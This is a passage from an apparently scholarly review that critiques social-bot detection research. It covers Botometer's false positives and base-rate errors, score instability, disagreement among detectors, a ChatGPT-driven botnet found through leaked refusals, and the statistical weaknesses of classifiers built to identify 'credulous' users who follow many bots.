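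The second setting was a study by Dunn and colleagues of tweets about vaccines. Dunn's group had scored 5.1 million accounts, found 197,971 above 0.5, and gave Gallwitz and Kreil the list. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account in order of ID, 132 in total. Eleven no longer existed, and 116 of the other 121 showed no sign of automation. The 116 included a trauma surgeon, a paediatric nurse and a former director at the World Health Organization, all using their real names. Two people had retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor that contained the word "vaccinations".

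The remaining five accounts used some automation, and none spread criticism of vaccines. One posted research jobs in the Netherlands, and another retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. The 11 missing accounts could have included more bots, since Twitter removes bots when it finds them. Even if all 11 were bots, 88% of the sampled accounts would be human.

Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other teams that checked Botometer's labels by hand. He et al. inspected a random sample of 500 people who had tweeted about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of the accounts. Poddar et al., who studied opinions about vaccines, checked 68 accounts with a score (probably the CAP) of at least 0.5 and found that one was automated.

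| Source of the accounts | Flagged accounts checked | Found to be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Tweets about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Tweets about masks | 29 | 0 |
| Opinions about vaccines during the pandemic | 68 | 1 |

Gallwitz and Kreil knew that Botometer had flagged every account they inspected, and they had argued against social bot research for years, so they may have been inclined to judge accounts human. They could also have mistaken a well-disguised bot for a person. But they published their lists with a comment on each account, and two teams with less at stake got similar results. At least in these four settings, nearly all the accounts flagged as bots belonged to people.

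### The arithmetic of rare bots

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce results like these. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots and mislabels 10% of the humans. It flags 45 of the 50 bots and 95 of the 950 humans, 140 accounts in all. A researcher who counts every flagged account as a bot would report that 14% of the accounts are bots, nearly three times the real share. About 68% of the flagged accounts (95 out of 140) are human.

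In general, if $p$ is the real share of bots, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of accounts that the detector flags is

$$q = pr + (1-p)f$$

and the share of flagged accounts that are human is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{q}$$

The first formula also works in reverse. A researcher who knows the error rates can estimate the real share of bots from the share that the detector flags:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

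In the example this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct.

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that any attempt to measure the share of bots with Botometer is circular. To decide whether an account with a given score is more likely to be a bot or a human, researchers need to know how common bots are. Raising the cut-off has the same effect as assuming that bots are rarer. Researchers who expect many bots can therefore choose a low cut-off and find many. Among the German party followers, for instance, a cut-off of 0.5 would have given 67% bots instead of 51.8%. The CAP doesn't solve the problem, because the developers got its prior of 15% from an earlier version of Botometer without checking the labels by hand.

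This criticism is right about studies that count labels and report the total, but it goes too far as a claim about what is possible. Researchers can use the reverse formula without knowing the share of bots beforehand. They need the recall and the false positive rate for the population under study, which they can measure by labelling a sample of it.

Estimating the share of bots in one population with error rates from another doesn't work, as Gallwitz and Kreil's figures show. Suppose Botometer flags 14% of a group and its recall is 39%, as it was for the Botwiki bots. The estimated share of bots is 35% with the false positive rate for Congress in 2019, 12% with the rate for NASA-related accounts, and zero with the rate for female directors. The rate for dpa staff gives a negative share, so the error rates used can't be right for the group.

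The estimate is least reliable when bots are rare, because nearly all the flagged accounts are then false positives. In the example with 5% bots, a researcher who assumed a false positive rate of 12% instead of the true 10% would estimate that 2.6% of accounts are bots, about half the real share.

### Who gets mislabelled

People who rarely tweet are at particular risk of a falsely high score. Gallwitz and Kreil found that a new account with a single tweet reliably scored close to the maximum, whoever ran it. Months or years of inactivity also seemed to raise the score. By May 2022 the Botometer website warned that scores for inactive accounts might be inaccurate, but a researcher who uses only the stored scores would not see the warning.

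Echeverría and colleagues had found the opposite in 2018, when Botometer gave low scores to almost all the "bursty bots". The two results probably come from different versions of Botometer, which may treat missing information differently.

How a study collects accounts therefore affects how many "bots" it finds. A list of followers includes many people who signed up, tweeted once and left, most of whom don't appear in a collection of tweets on a topic. At the same cut-off of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67% of the German party followers but only 3.9% of the accounts that had tweeted about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil attribute much of this difference to inactive accounts.

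Botometer can also mistake people for bots because they are very active. He and colleagues described many of the accounts that it had flagged in the debate over masks as hyperactive. These people tweeted a great deal, but they also held conversations with other users and showed no sign of automation.

Accuracy also seems to depend on an account's language. As well as the results for German politicians, the rate for staff of the German news agency dpa was twice that for Reuters journalists, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Botometer's developers, Yang and colleagues, accept that it is less accurate for accounts in languages other than English.

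Organisations are harder to judge because some schedule their posts, which makes them partly automated. The 121 accounts in the vaccine sample included the World Association for Medical Law, a Canadian academy for the history of pharmacy and a kidney department in Nebraska. Botometer also gave @POTUS, the US president's official account, 3.2 out of 5 in January 2021 and 3.8 in May 2022. Labelling some of these accounts as bots may be defensible, but it would mislead anyone who takes "bot" to mean a fake person.

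### How much the scores change

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected daily scores for three months. The table gives the share of accounts whose scores crossed a cut-off at least once in that time, which would have changed their label from "human" to "bot" or back.

| Group | Score of 0.76 | CAP of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German-language bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots labelled by volunteers | 13.9% | 17.7% |
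| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Humans labelled by volunteers | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

One unusual day out of about ninety is enough to put an account in this table, so the share that would change between any two days is smaller. Still, two researchers who each scored the declared bots on a single day, a month apart, could get noticeably different lists. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser conclude that studies that use scores from only one day or week are hard to replicate.

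Ng, Robertson and Carley (2021), of Carnegie Mellon University, tested how many tweets their university's detector, Bot-hunter, needs before its scores settle. For *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores*, they collected tweets from 5,000 accounts for 150 days and rescored each account as its tweets accumulated. The scores moved most over the first 20 tweets and levelled off at around 400, when the remaining changes were about a hundredth of a point, too small to affect many labels. The researchers recommend using at least 20 to 50 tweets per account and a cut-off of 0.70. Bot-hunter is also a random forest, but it is a different detector, so these numbers don't carry over directly to Botometer.

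Ng (2022), summarizing the group's later journal article in *Stabilizing a Supervised Bot Detection Algorithm*, separates the score from the label. A consistent score needs about 40 tweets or 20 days of data, and a consistent label needs about half as much. With a cut-off of 0.75, around 13% of accounts changed label at least once, and the most changeable account did so 19 times. Ng suggests that such accounts may be cyborgs, which a person and a program run together.

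The Bot-hunter tests added each new tweet to all the earlier ones, so successive tweets had less and less effect on the score. Botometer's scores may never settle in the same way, because it uses only the latest 200 tweets.

A stable score can also be consistently wrong. At the recommended cut-off of 0.70, Bot-hunter labelled almost half of the 5,000 randomly sampled accounts as bots on the first day. Botometer's developers had estimated that at most 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter suspended 13.6% of the sampled accounts within six months. Bot-hunter had labelled 60% of the suspended accounts as bots, not much more than the share for the whole sample.

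### Detectors that find different bots

If two detectors were both accurate, they would flag mostly the same accounts. Schuchard and Crooks (2021), in *Insights into elections*, tested this by comparing Botometer, Bot-hunter and DeBot using 43.5 million tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections, from about 3.2 million accounts. For Botometer and Bot-hunter they set a high cut-off of 0.80, to include only the clearest cases.

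Bot-hunter flagged 130,553 accounts, Botometer 121,780 and DeBot 20,605. All three agreed on only the eight accounts mentioned earlier. The next table compares the overlaps with the number one would expect if each detector had picked its accounts at random. (The study counts the eight separately from the pairs, and the table adds them back.)

| Detectors | Accounts flagged by all of them | Expected by chance |
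|---|---|---|
| Botometer and Bot-hunter | 16,573 | About 4,970 |
| DeBot and Bot-hunter | 1,485 | About 840 |
| DeBot and Botometer | 396 | About 780 |
| All three | 8 | About 32 |

Botometer and Bot-hunter, both random forests trained on labelled accounts, agree more than three times as often as they would by chance. DeBot and Botometer agree only half as often as they would by chance, so an account on DeBot's list was less likely than average to get a high score from Botometer.

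Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the comparison. Schuchard and Crooks looked for the accounts in DeBot's archive of previously caught bots rather than running DeBot on the election tweets, so it could never have flagged most of the others. Botometer couldn't score accounts that Twitter had already removed. The high cut-off also excluded accounts that one detector placed at 0.85 and another at 0.75. Nobody checked who ran the accounts, so the overlaps can't show which detector was right.

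The choice of detector nevertheless changes what a study would find. DeBot's list included more than 20 of the 100 accounts that retweeted the most other accounts. Botometer's bots were more prominent on a measure that gives weight to links with well-connected accounts. No two detectors flagged the same account among the top 50 on any of four such measures.

Martini and colleagues (2021) compared three detection methods in five political debates, and Cresci and colleagues cite that study as a warning that different detectors can give inconsistent results. According to *A Network Topology Approach to Bot Classification* (2018), Gilani and colleagues found that Botometer agreed with human annotators on only 48% of the accounts in a new dataset. Some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes.

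*Bot-Match* (2020) describes a case in which the bots were easier to identify. During an intimidation campaign in autumn 2017, a freelance journalist's follower count rose from about 20,000 to about 50,000, and most of the new followers were bots. Of these accounts, 4,312 had handles made of 15 random characters. Botometer found only bots with such handles. Bot-hunter flagged 28,406 accounts, close to the number of followers gained, but its developers had tuned it to catch as many bots as possible, at the risk of more false positives.

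### Accounts that post text from ChatGPT

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) explain that they found the ChatGPT network mentioned earlier through its operator's carelessness. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often called itself an AI language model, and the operator's software posted some of these refusals as tweets.

A search for the phrase "as an ai language model" found 9,112 accounts. The researchers inspected 100 and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. In total, 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had linked to at least one of these sites, and the researchers named this group the fox8 botnet.

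With a cut-off of 2.5 out of 5, Botometer flagged almost none of the 1,140 accounts as bots. Its scores for particular types of bot did no better. The developers had trained this version before ChatGPT existed, and each account looked ordinary on its own. On average, the accounts had 74 followers, 140 friends and 150 tweets, and most were more than seven years old. They posted a mix of original tweets, replies and retweets, along with selfies stolen from other sites.

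Nobody reports running ClassA on the fox8 accounts, but their profiles suggest that it would have had trouble classifying them too. ClassA's top-ranked feature is the number of friends divided by the square of the number of followers. This is about 0.03 for an account with the average fox8 counts, compared with about 1.4 for the fake followers that the Pisa group bought in 2013. An average fox8 account would also easily meet the rule that a genuine account has at least 30 followers.

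The accounts were much easier to recognise as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the network, and this number varied far less than it does among real users. They also replied to one another about twelve times as often as other accounts that had posted the same phrase.

Yang and Menczer also tried to detect the text itself, using an OpenAI classifier that scored how likely a text was to come from a language model. They averaged its scores over each account's tweets. On a test set of 1,140 fox8 accounts and 1,140 humans, the best cut-off gave an F-measure of 0.84. But when they applied it to 1,986 random accounts, it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, which tend to get high scores. For example, "thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60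 out of 100. OpenAI classed such scores as unclear, but they are above the researchers' cut-off of 52.7. As with Botometer, a method that did well on a balanced test set gave mostly false positives where bots were rare.

The fox8 accounts are a single network, and the researchers found them only because the operator forgot to filter out the refusals. More careful operators may run their accounts differently, but those accounts are also harder to find, and today's language models write far better than the ChatGPT of early 2023. In the 2025 version of their reply, Cresci and colleagues say that AI-powered bots evade current detection models. They add that the loss of free data access has hurt researchers more than bot operators, who can run accounts from cheap or virtual phones without using the API.

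### The dispute over Botometer

Gallwitz and Kreil draw the broadest conclusion from the false positives, calling social bot research "fundamentally flawed". They advise readers to ignore any claim about the number or influence of bots that doesn't come with a list of accounts. They also write that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, which they define as an automated account that poses as a person and is meant to manipulate public opinion.

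The fox8 accounts, which became known a year later, fit most of that definition. They posed as people and ran largely on software, but they mainly promoted cryptocurrency websites rather than a political cause.

Cresci and colleagues respond that Gallwitz and Kreil judge Botometer by a definition of "bot" that its developers don't use. The developers count partly automated accounts as bots, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil treated feeds of news headlines and accounts that repost from other apps as human. Cresci and colleagues also accuse them of changing their criteria during the study and of handling suspended accounts inconsistently.

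The definition of a bot affects the number of errors but can't explain most of them. Among the 109 party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil mention a local party branch that reposted from Facebook and Instagram, a user who had posted some Instagram links, and six people who had sent at least one tweet through a game. Counting all eight as bots would still leave 93% of the labels wrong. In the vaccine sample, the 116 accounts they counted as human showed no automation.

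The reply is more persuasive about the scope of Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion. They tested one detector, which judges accounts one at a time, so their results are little evidence about methods that look for groups acting together. Cresci and colleagues point to studies that led platforms to remove malicious accounts, and to an alert about stock manipulation that the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued in 2014 after earlier research on bots. These examples support bot research in general more than Botometer. In one of them, the fox8 study, a text search found the bots and Botometer missed them.

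The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues reject the idea that bot detection is solved or that one detector can find every kind of bot. They tell researchers to have several people independently check some of the labels by hand, using published criteria. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser give similar advice and recommend a measure of agreement that allows for chance. They don't consider Botometer a bad tool, and they acknowledge that version 4 performs better than the version they tested. But they think its results are too uncertain for large studies that rely on it alone.

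The developers had also warned against fixed cut-offs, writing on their website that it was "tempting to set some arbitrary threshold score" but that doing so was probably not the best way to think about the score. Many researchers set one anyway, so they are partly to blame for the resulting errors.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advise against comparing the scores of whole groups, which the developers prefer, because human-only groups such as the German and American politicians had different score distributions. A difference between two groups could therefore come from their language or how often they tweet. To rule that out, a researcher would need to label some accounts in both groups.

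## Using bot-detection features to find people who follow many bots

The Pisa and Indiana groups chose their features to describe bots. From 2019 onwards, researchers in L'Aquila, Lucca and Pisa used the same features to find people who follow many bots, because such people see more of what bots post and may pass it on. The researchers called these people credulous users, which they admit is an abuse of language. They defined a credulous user as a human account that ranks high for the bots that a detector finds among the accounts it follows. They did not ask the owners what they believed, or whether they knew that they were following bots.

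To find people who follow many bots, *Identification of credulous users on twitter* (Balestrucci and De Nicola, 2019) ranked users by checking all their friends, which takes a lot of data. *Do you really follow them?* (Balestrucci, De Nicola and colleagues, 2019) then trained a classifier to find these users without checking their friends. Balestrucci's doctoral thesis, *Potential Target Audience of Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), describes both methods most fully.

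### The people and their friends

For the classifier, the researchers merged three public datasets into a single set of 12,961 accounts, of which 7,165 were bots and 5,796 were humans. The humans included volunteers and Italian voters from the ClassA study, people who had answered questions about earthquakes, and accounts that the Indiana group's volunteers had labelled as human.

Twitter's API call limits made it impractical to check everyone's friends, so the researchers kept only the 2,838 people who followed at most 400 accounts. Balestrucci also justifies this cutoff by noting that Twitter capped how many accounts a user could follow in a day and that the most active users had a median of 456 friends. The cutoff removed 51% of the humans. Someone who follows thousands of accounts may choose them quite differently, so the results don't carry over to such people.

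The researchers then collected data on 421,121 accounts, including 833 million tweets, which took up about three terabytes. (The thesis puts the number of friends at 406,810 and doesn't explain the difference.)

### Deciding which friends are bots

To label the friends, the researchers trained their own bot detector on the 12,961 accounts. They tried 19 learning algorithms on three sets of features. The first was ClassA-, the eighteen-feature version of ClassA. The second, Botometer+, consists of twelve numbers:

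- Botometer's sub-scores for its six groups of features
- its English and language-independent overall scores
- the CAP for each of those two scores
- the number of tweets and the number of mentions that the researchers had sent to Botometer for scoring

The third set combined the other two.

A random forest did best with each feature set. In cross-validation, it classified 97.97% of accounts correctly with Botometer+, 95.84% with ClassA- and 98.33% with both. Tuning raised the accuracy with both sets to 98.41%. The combined set needed much more data, but Balestrucci preferred it because each percentage point of accuracy lost would mean about 4,000 more mislabelled friends.

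In their 2021 article, Balestrucci and colleagues instead report that they chose the ClassA- detector because it was nearly as accurate and didn't depend on Botometer's web service. If that detector labelled the friends, its cross-validation accuracy implies about 17,500 wrong labels instead of about 6,700. They don't mention that the earlier paper described a different detector.

Both numbers are probably too low. Botometer's developers had trained it on accounts from the same collections, so the Botometer+ result partly reflects accounts in Botometer's training data. The merged dataset also contains bought followers and spambots, which are easy to tell apart from its human accounts. The researchers' first study used only the accounts that the Indiana volunteers had labelled, and its best detector was right 82.26% of the time. Ordinary people's friends may resemble those accounts more than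 bought followers, but nobody labelled a sample of the friends by hand to check.

### Four ranking rules

Let $f$ be the number of a person's friends, $b$ the number of those friends that the detector labels as bots, and $a$ the age of the person's account in months. The subscript "max" marks the largest value in the dataset. The researchers ranked everyone by four rules:

$$R_1 = \frac{b}{f} \qquad R_2 = \frac{b}{b_{max}} \times \frac{f}{f_{max}}$$

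$$R_3 = \frac{R_1}{a} \qquad R_4 = R_2 \times \frac{a}{a_{max}}$$

$R_1$ is the bot-friend share, the proportion of a person's friends that the detector labels as bots. A person with five friends, three of them bots, would have a very high share but see little from bots. $R_2$ is meant to correct for this. Since the two maximums are the same for everybody, $R_2$ ranks people by the number of bot friends multiplied by the number of friends. If two people have the same bot-friend share but one has twice as many friends, that person's $R_2$ is four times as high.

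The other two rules also use the account's age, but in opposite directions. $R_3$ favours new accounts, on the assumption that experienced users choose their friends more carefully. $R_4$ favours old accounts, on the assumption that users with newer accounts have become better at filtering out bots.

Three invented people show how the rules combine.

| | Friends | Bot friends | Age in months | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_3$ | $R_4$ |
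|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.0200 | 0.03 |
| Ben | 400 | 80 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.0025 | 0.89 |
| Carla | 300 | 90 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.0075 | 0.38 |

Anna ranks first under $R_1$ and $R_3$ but last under $R_2$ and $R_4$. Ben's ranks are the reverse, and Carla is second every time. If a researcher counted people as credulous when they were in the top two of all four rankings, only Carla would qualify, even though bots make up a larger share of Anna's friends than of Carla's.

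The real study worked in the same way on a larger scale. The researchers took the top 753 people from each of the four lists and labelled the 316 who appeared in all four as credulous, which is 11% of the 2,838 people. They chose 753 to keep the proportion used in the first study, which had taken the top 200 of 754 people. The researchers had picked that earlier cut-off by trial, so no natural boundary separates the 316 from everyone else.

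Taking the intersection of the four rules isn't the best way to find people who follow many bots. In the first study, the detector labelled 14% of all the friends as bots, compared with 29% of the friends of the 63 people who were in the top 200 under every rule. Balestrucci concludes that combining the rules works best, but this compares groups of different sizes. Among the friends of the 100 people with the highest $R_1$, 34% were labelled as bots, so the top 63 by $R_1$ alone would almost certainly have had more bots among their friends than the 63 people in the intersection.

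### A classifier that ignores the friends

The researchers then trained new classifiers to tell the 316 people labelled credulous from the other 2,522, using only features of the people's own accounts. The imbalance was a problem because a program that labelled nobody as credulous would be right 89% of the time. A common remedy is to generate artificial examples of the rarer group, but Balestrucci rejected it because it could produce impossible accounts, such as one that is a few days old and has thousands of tweets.

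The researchers randomly divided the 2,522 people into eight groups of about 316 and combined each group with all 316 credulous people. This gave them eight balanced datasets, on which guessing would be right half the time. They cross-validated every algorithm on each dataset and averaged the results.

The table compares the three sets of features on both tasks. The columns for a single feature give the accuracy of the one-rule classifier, 1R.

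| Features | Finding bots, best algorithm | Finding bots, single feature | Finding credulous people, best algorithm | Finding credulous people, single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassA- | 95.84% | 84.51% | 93.27% | 93.27% |
| Botometer+ | 97.97% | 95.25% | 67.81% | 63.54% |
| Both | 98.33% | 95.29% | 93.27% | 93.27% |

ClassA- was far better than Botometer+ at finding credulous people, although Botometer+ was better at finding bots. Adding Botometer+ to ClassA- did not change the best result, because the one-rule classifier used the same ClassA- feature both times.

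A single feature did best, which is odd because the other ClassA- features raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when the task was to find bots. They added nothing for finding credulous people, and nine more elaborate algorithms, including the random forest, finished less than a percentage point behind the one-rule classifier. The random forest ranked people better, though, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.93. Most algorithms that don't use thresholds did much worse. A support vector machine, for example, was right 75% of the time. This pattern suggests that a sharp dividing line on one feature separates credulous people from others.

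### Scores instead of features

As in the later comparison by De Nicola and colleagues, the classifiers received Botometer's final scores, not the thousand features used to compute them. The low accuracy of Botometer+ therefore doesn't show that those features are useless for finding credulous people.

A summary score discards most of the information needed to find people who follow many bots. For example, the number of followers is one of many inputs to Botometer's user score, so two people can both have a user score of 0.2 when one has 30 followers and the other has 3,000. A classifier given only the score can't tell them apart, but ClassA- gives the classifier the follower count itself.

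All 2,838 accounts are also supposed to belong to humans. Botometer's developers trained it to give humans low scores whatever their differences, so its scores are a poor basis for dividing humans into two groups, and 67.81% is a respectable result. Balestrucci and colleagues list the failure of the more complex features as something to investigate. The obvious test would be to retrain a classifier on the features behind the scores. This might well close the gap, since those features cover an account's friends, followers and tweets.

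### What the single feature picks up

The 2019 paper, the 2021 article and the thesis don't name the feature the one-rule classifier used or give its threshold. The feature was almost certainly the number of friends divided by the square of the number of followers. It came first on all three measures that Balestrucci and colleagues later used to rank the ClassA- features, and one of those measures is based on the same one-rule method. The table gives the top six features, with each measure scaled so that the best feature scores 1.

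| Feature | One-rule accuracy | Information gain | Used in the ranking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends / followers² | 1.000 | 1.000 | Friends only |
| At least half as many followers as friends | 0.977 | 0.894 | Friends only |
| Number of followers | 0.889 | 0.620 | No |
| Number of tweets | 0.768 | 0.323 | No |
| Number of friends | 0.720 | 0.273 | Yes |
| Following rate | 0.712 | 0.255 | Friends only |

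Part of the classifier's success comes from how the labels were defined. All four ranking rules use the number of friends, and two use the account's age. Both are also ClassA- features, so a classifier can partly reconstruct the rules without learning anything about bots. If two people have the same share of bots among their friends, $R_2$ and $R_4$ rank the one with more friends higher. A classifier that picked people with nearly 400 friends would therefore do better than chance even if bots were spread evenly among everybody's friends.

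This overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the number of friends and the account's age should be the best features, but the number of friends ranks fifth and age isn't in the top six. The three best features all use the number of followers, which none of the four rules includes.

With friends capped at 400, the top feature depends mostly on followers. A person with 300 friends and 30 followers has a value of 300 / 30² = 0.33, while one with 300 of each has a value of 0.003. Credulous people most likely have few followers for the number of accounts they follow. This is an inference, because the researchers report that the two groups differ significantly in friends, followers and tweets but don't publish the averages. They had proposed comparing the features' values in credulous people with those in bots, which would have shown whether the inference is correct.

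The same feature came first when the Pisa group ranked the ClassA features for detecting fake followers. The classifier may therefore be selecting humans whose profiles resemble those of fake followers. Such people could include newcomers, people who read Twitter without posting much, and people who follow celebrities who don't follow them back. Balestrucci also notices a resemblance and suggests that bots and their victims may share features that are hard to disguise. People with few followers may really follow more bots. But when Balestrucci used the same profile features to predict the share of bots among the accounts a person follows, the predictions were only slightly better than guessing the average. That result is hard to reconcile with a profile feature that identifies the heaviest followers of bots with 93% accuracy.

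The source of the accounts is another possible explanation. The 2,838 people came from three datasets collected in different ways, and Hays and colleagues found that simple rules can often distinguish one dataset from another. If most of the 316 came from one dataset whose members had few followers, the classifier could be recognising the dataset. The studies don't report how many of the 316 came from each dataset, which the researchers could easily have checked.

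The feature ranking also contains a contradiction. The second-ranked feature is a yes-or-no feature that splits people at the point where they have half as many followers as friends. The following rate, defined as friends divided by the sum of friends and followers, is two thirds at that point, as it is for a person with 200 friends and 100 followers. Splitting the rate at two thirds therefore produces the same two groups, so the rate must carry at least as much information as the yes-or-no feature. In the published ranking, it carries less than a third as much.

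If the researchers' program calculated the following rate as friends divided by the account's age, as in the original ClassA, the contradiction disappears and only the description is wrong. If the description is right, the program miscalculated at least one of the two features. A mistake in how it handled followers could affect all three of the best features, so they are worth recalculating before anyone relies on the result.

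### Errors that pass into the labels

Every label depends on how the detector classifies a few hundred friends. Random errors would largely cancel out, but bot detectors make systematic ones. Botometer, for instance, has given high scores to organisations, people who rarely tweet and people who tweet in languages other than English.

Suppose that two people each have 300 friends, of whom 15 are bots, and that the detector catches 90% of bots. One person mainly follows active individuals, and the detector mislabels 2% of the human friends. It then labels about 19 friends as bots, or 6%. The other follows local clubs, news feeds and people who have stopped tweeting, and the detector mislabels 20% of them. It labels about 70 friends as bots, or 24%. The second person would rank much higher for credulity although both follow the same number of bots. (All these figures are invented.)

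In the first study, Balestrucci took the 14% of friends labelled as bots as confirmation that about 15% of Twitter accounts are bots. But a detector that mislabelled 14% of humans would produce the same figure even if all the friends were human. The study's detector was 82% accurate on its training accounts, so it could easily have made errors on this scale.

A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict the detector's mistakes as well as its correct labels. The 93% measures agreement with those labels, so it doesn't show how many of the 316 really follow unusual numbers of bots.

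The detector also doesn't distinguish bots that openly post the time or quotes from films from bots that pose as people. Somebody who enjoys automated art accounts could therefore be labelled credulous for following bots on purpose. Balestrucci accepts that credulity can't be observed and that the number of bots a person follows only helps to infer it. The thesis gives the example of an account set up to monitor bots, which the method could also label as credulous.

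### From balanced data to real populations

The one-rule classifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88 on the balanced datasets. Its precision is lower in the full group of 2,838, where only 11% of people are labeled credulous, because there are many more non-credulous people to mislabel. A recall of 0.88 means that the classifier finds about 278 of the 316 credulous people. A precision of 0.99 on balanced data means that it mislabels about 0.9% of the others, or roughly 22 of the 2,522. Its precision in the full group is then 278 / (278 + 22), or about 0.93. Because the published precision is rounded, the full-group precision could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.96.

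The classifier therefore still performs well at the natural rate. The same conversion lowers the precision of Botometer+ much more. Its best classifier had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.69, so it would find about 218 of the 316 but also flag about 819 others, which means only about one in five of the people it flagged would have the label.

These figures apply only to people like those in the sample. Balestrucci later took a very different population, people who had tweeted particular political or gossip stories, removed the likely bots, and ran the credulous classifier on the rest. The thesis gives separate counts for people who posted true stories and false stories on each topic. In each of these four groups, the classifier labelled between 67% and 74% of the humans as credulous.

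In the original sample it would have flagged about 11%. If its error rates were the same in the new population, correcting the flagged share for those errors would imply that nearly 80% of these people were credulous. A label designed for the top ninth of users has little meaning when it covers most of them. People who share news stories might follow more bots than others do, but more probably friends and followers are distributed differently in the new population, so the original threshold no longer suits it. Checking the friends of even a few hundred of the new accounts would have shown which explanation is right, but the thesis doesn't report such a check.

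Balestrucci tested whether the result depended on how many people counted as credulous. Taking the top 946 people from each list gave 443 credulous users, and taking the top 1,030 gave 502. ClassA- kept its lead at every cut-off. Its best accuracy fell to 90.08% and then to 88.70%, while Botometer+ stayed below 68%. Balestrucci had expected the fall and attributes it to "fake" credulous users who enter the group when the cut-off is looser. But a looser cut-off also puts the boundary where more people have similar ranks, which would make the task harder even if there were no real difference between true and fake credulous users.

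### The case for a cheap screen

The researchers' main argument for the classifier is that it needs much less data. Labeling the 2,838 people by checking their friends required data on 421,121 accounts, while the classifier needs only the 2,838 profiles.

Under the call limits that the Pisa group reported in 2015, a program could fetch those profiles in under three minutes. The saving is smaller than the 833 million tweets suggest, because most of that data was used to label the friends with Botometer's help, and a researcher could label them with the ClassA- detector instead. Fetching 2,838 lists of friends at one a minute would take about 47 hours, and fetching the friends' profiles another six. A researcher could then count the bots directly, with the accuracy of a ClassA- detector, after just over two days, which is a fairly short time. For a million people, however, fetching the lists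 of friends alone would take nearly two years, whereas fetching the people's own profiles would take about 14 hours. The shortcut is therefore most useful for screening very large groups.

Balestrucci and De Nicola suggest that service providers could show credulous users warnings, scan their activity for early signs of attacks, or take more active measures to limit the harm. Balestrucci and colleagues also suggest looking for new bots among the friends of credulous users. That search could work even if the label is unrelated to gullibility, as long as the people it picks out follow more bots than average.

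The proposal about warnings is weaker. A platform already stores the list of accounts each person follows, so it could run its own bot detector once on every account and count the likely bots on each list instead of guessing from the profile. It could also tell users which of their friends look automated, which is more useful than a general warning. An unnecessary warning does little harm, but restricting what a person can do would require far better evidence than a ratio of friends to followers.

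### Other ways to define a susceptible user

Other researchers have defined susceptibility by what people do when they encounter bots or false stories. *When social bots attack* (Wagner, Mitter and colleagues, 2012) used data from a contest in early 2011 in which three teams built bots to attract attention from 500 Twitter users. The targets were all interested in cats, and nobody told them about the contest. One bot posed as a young woman who had just moved to the city. The winner, @JamesMTitus, posed as a 24-year-old cat lover from New Zealand. A team earned one point when a target followed its main bot and three when a target replied to it, mentioned it or retweeted it.

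Wagner and colleagues counted a target as susceptible after any one of these actions. Balestrucci and colleagues describe this definition as covering mentions, retweets and replies, but it also includes following a bot. That makes it closer to their own definition of a credulous user than they suggest, although Wagner and colleagues required only one follow, whereas a credulous user must follow many bots compared with other people.

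About 200 of the 500 targets responded in some way, 87 of them on the second day of the contest. Wagner and colleagues suspected that some of these early responders used software that follows people back automatically. They also had few earlier tweets from these users, so they excluded everyone who responded before day 7. This left 76 susceptible users and 298 others.

The best classifiers used 97 features of the users' language, behaviour and networks, and were right 71% of the time on balanced data. Susceptible people interacted with more users, wrote more conversational tweets and used more words for emotions and social life. The researchers had less success predicting how often a susceptible person would interact with the bots, as might be expected with 97 features and only 76 people.

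This accuracy is far below 93%, but the labels are better. The researchers knew which accounts were bots because the teams had built them, so the data contained no errors from a bot detector. The labels were also based on whether people responded to bots that were trying to get a response. But these people were cat lovers replying to a friendly stranger about cats, and they hadn't necessarily been deceived about anything important.

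The two definitions may pick out quite different people. In the contest, the susceptible users were sociable, and others often followed them or replied to them. The credulous users have few followers, if the reading of the top feature is right. Wald and colleagues (2013) also studied people who reply to bots or follow them. According to Balestrucci and colleagues, the best predictors in that study were the numbers of friends and followers and a commercial score of online influence. This supports a link between profile counts and contact with bots, but not the claim that a single count is enough to identify a credulous user.

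In *How gullible are you?*, Shen, Cowell and colleagues (2019) studied susceptibility to fake news rather than to bots. According to Balestrucci and colleagues, the study began with people who had replied to stories already known to be false. Crowdworkers sorted users into five types of susceptibility, and a classifier predicted the type with an AUC of 0.82. The most useful information was a combination of user, network and tweet-content features.

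Judging people by their replies comes closer to the everyday meaning of gullible than counting the bots they follow. Someone still has to read the replies, since a person may answer a false story to correct it. The AUC of 0.82 isn't comparable to the one-rule classifier's 0.93, because telling five types apart is harder than telling two and the labels measure different things.

Badawy, Lerman and Ferrara (2019) use a fourth definition in *Who falls for online political manipulation*. They tried to predict which users spread content from Russian trolls before the 2016 US election, and collected over 43 million election posts from about 5.7 million users. Their definition includes people who spread the content knowingly or unknowingly, so it too identifies people by their role in spreading messages, without showing whether they were fooled.

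## Predicting the share of bots a person follows, and whether they spread bot content

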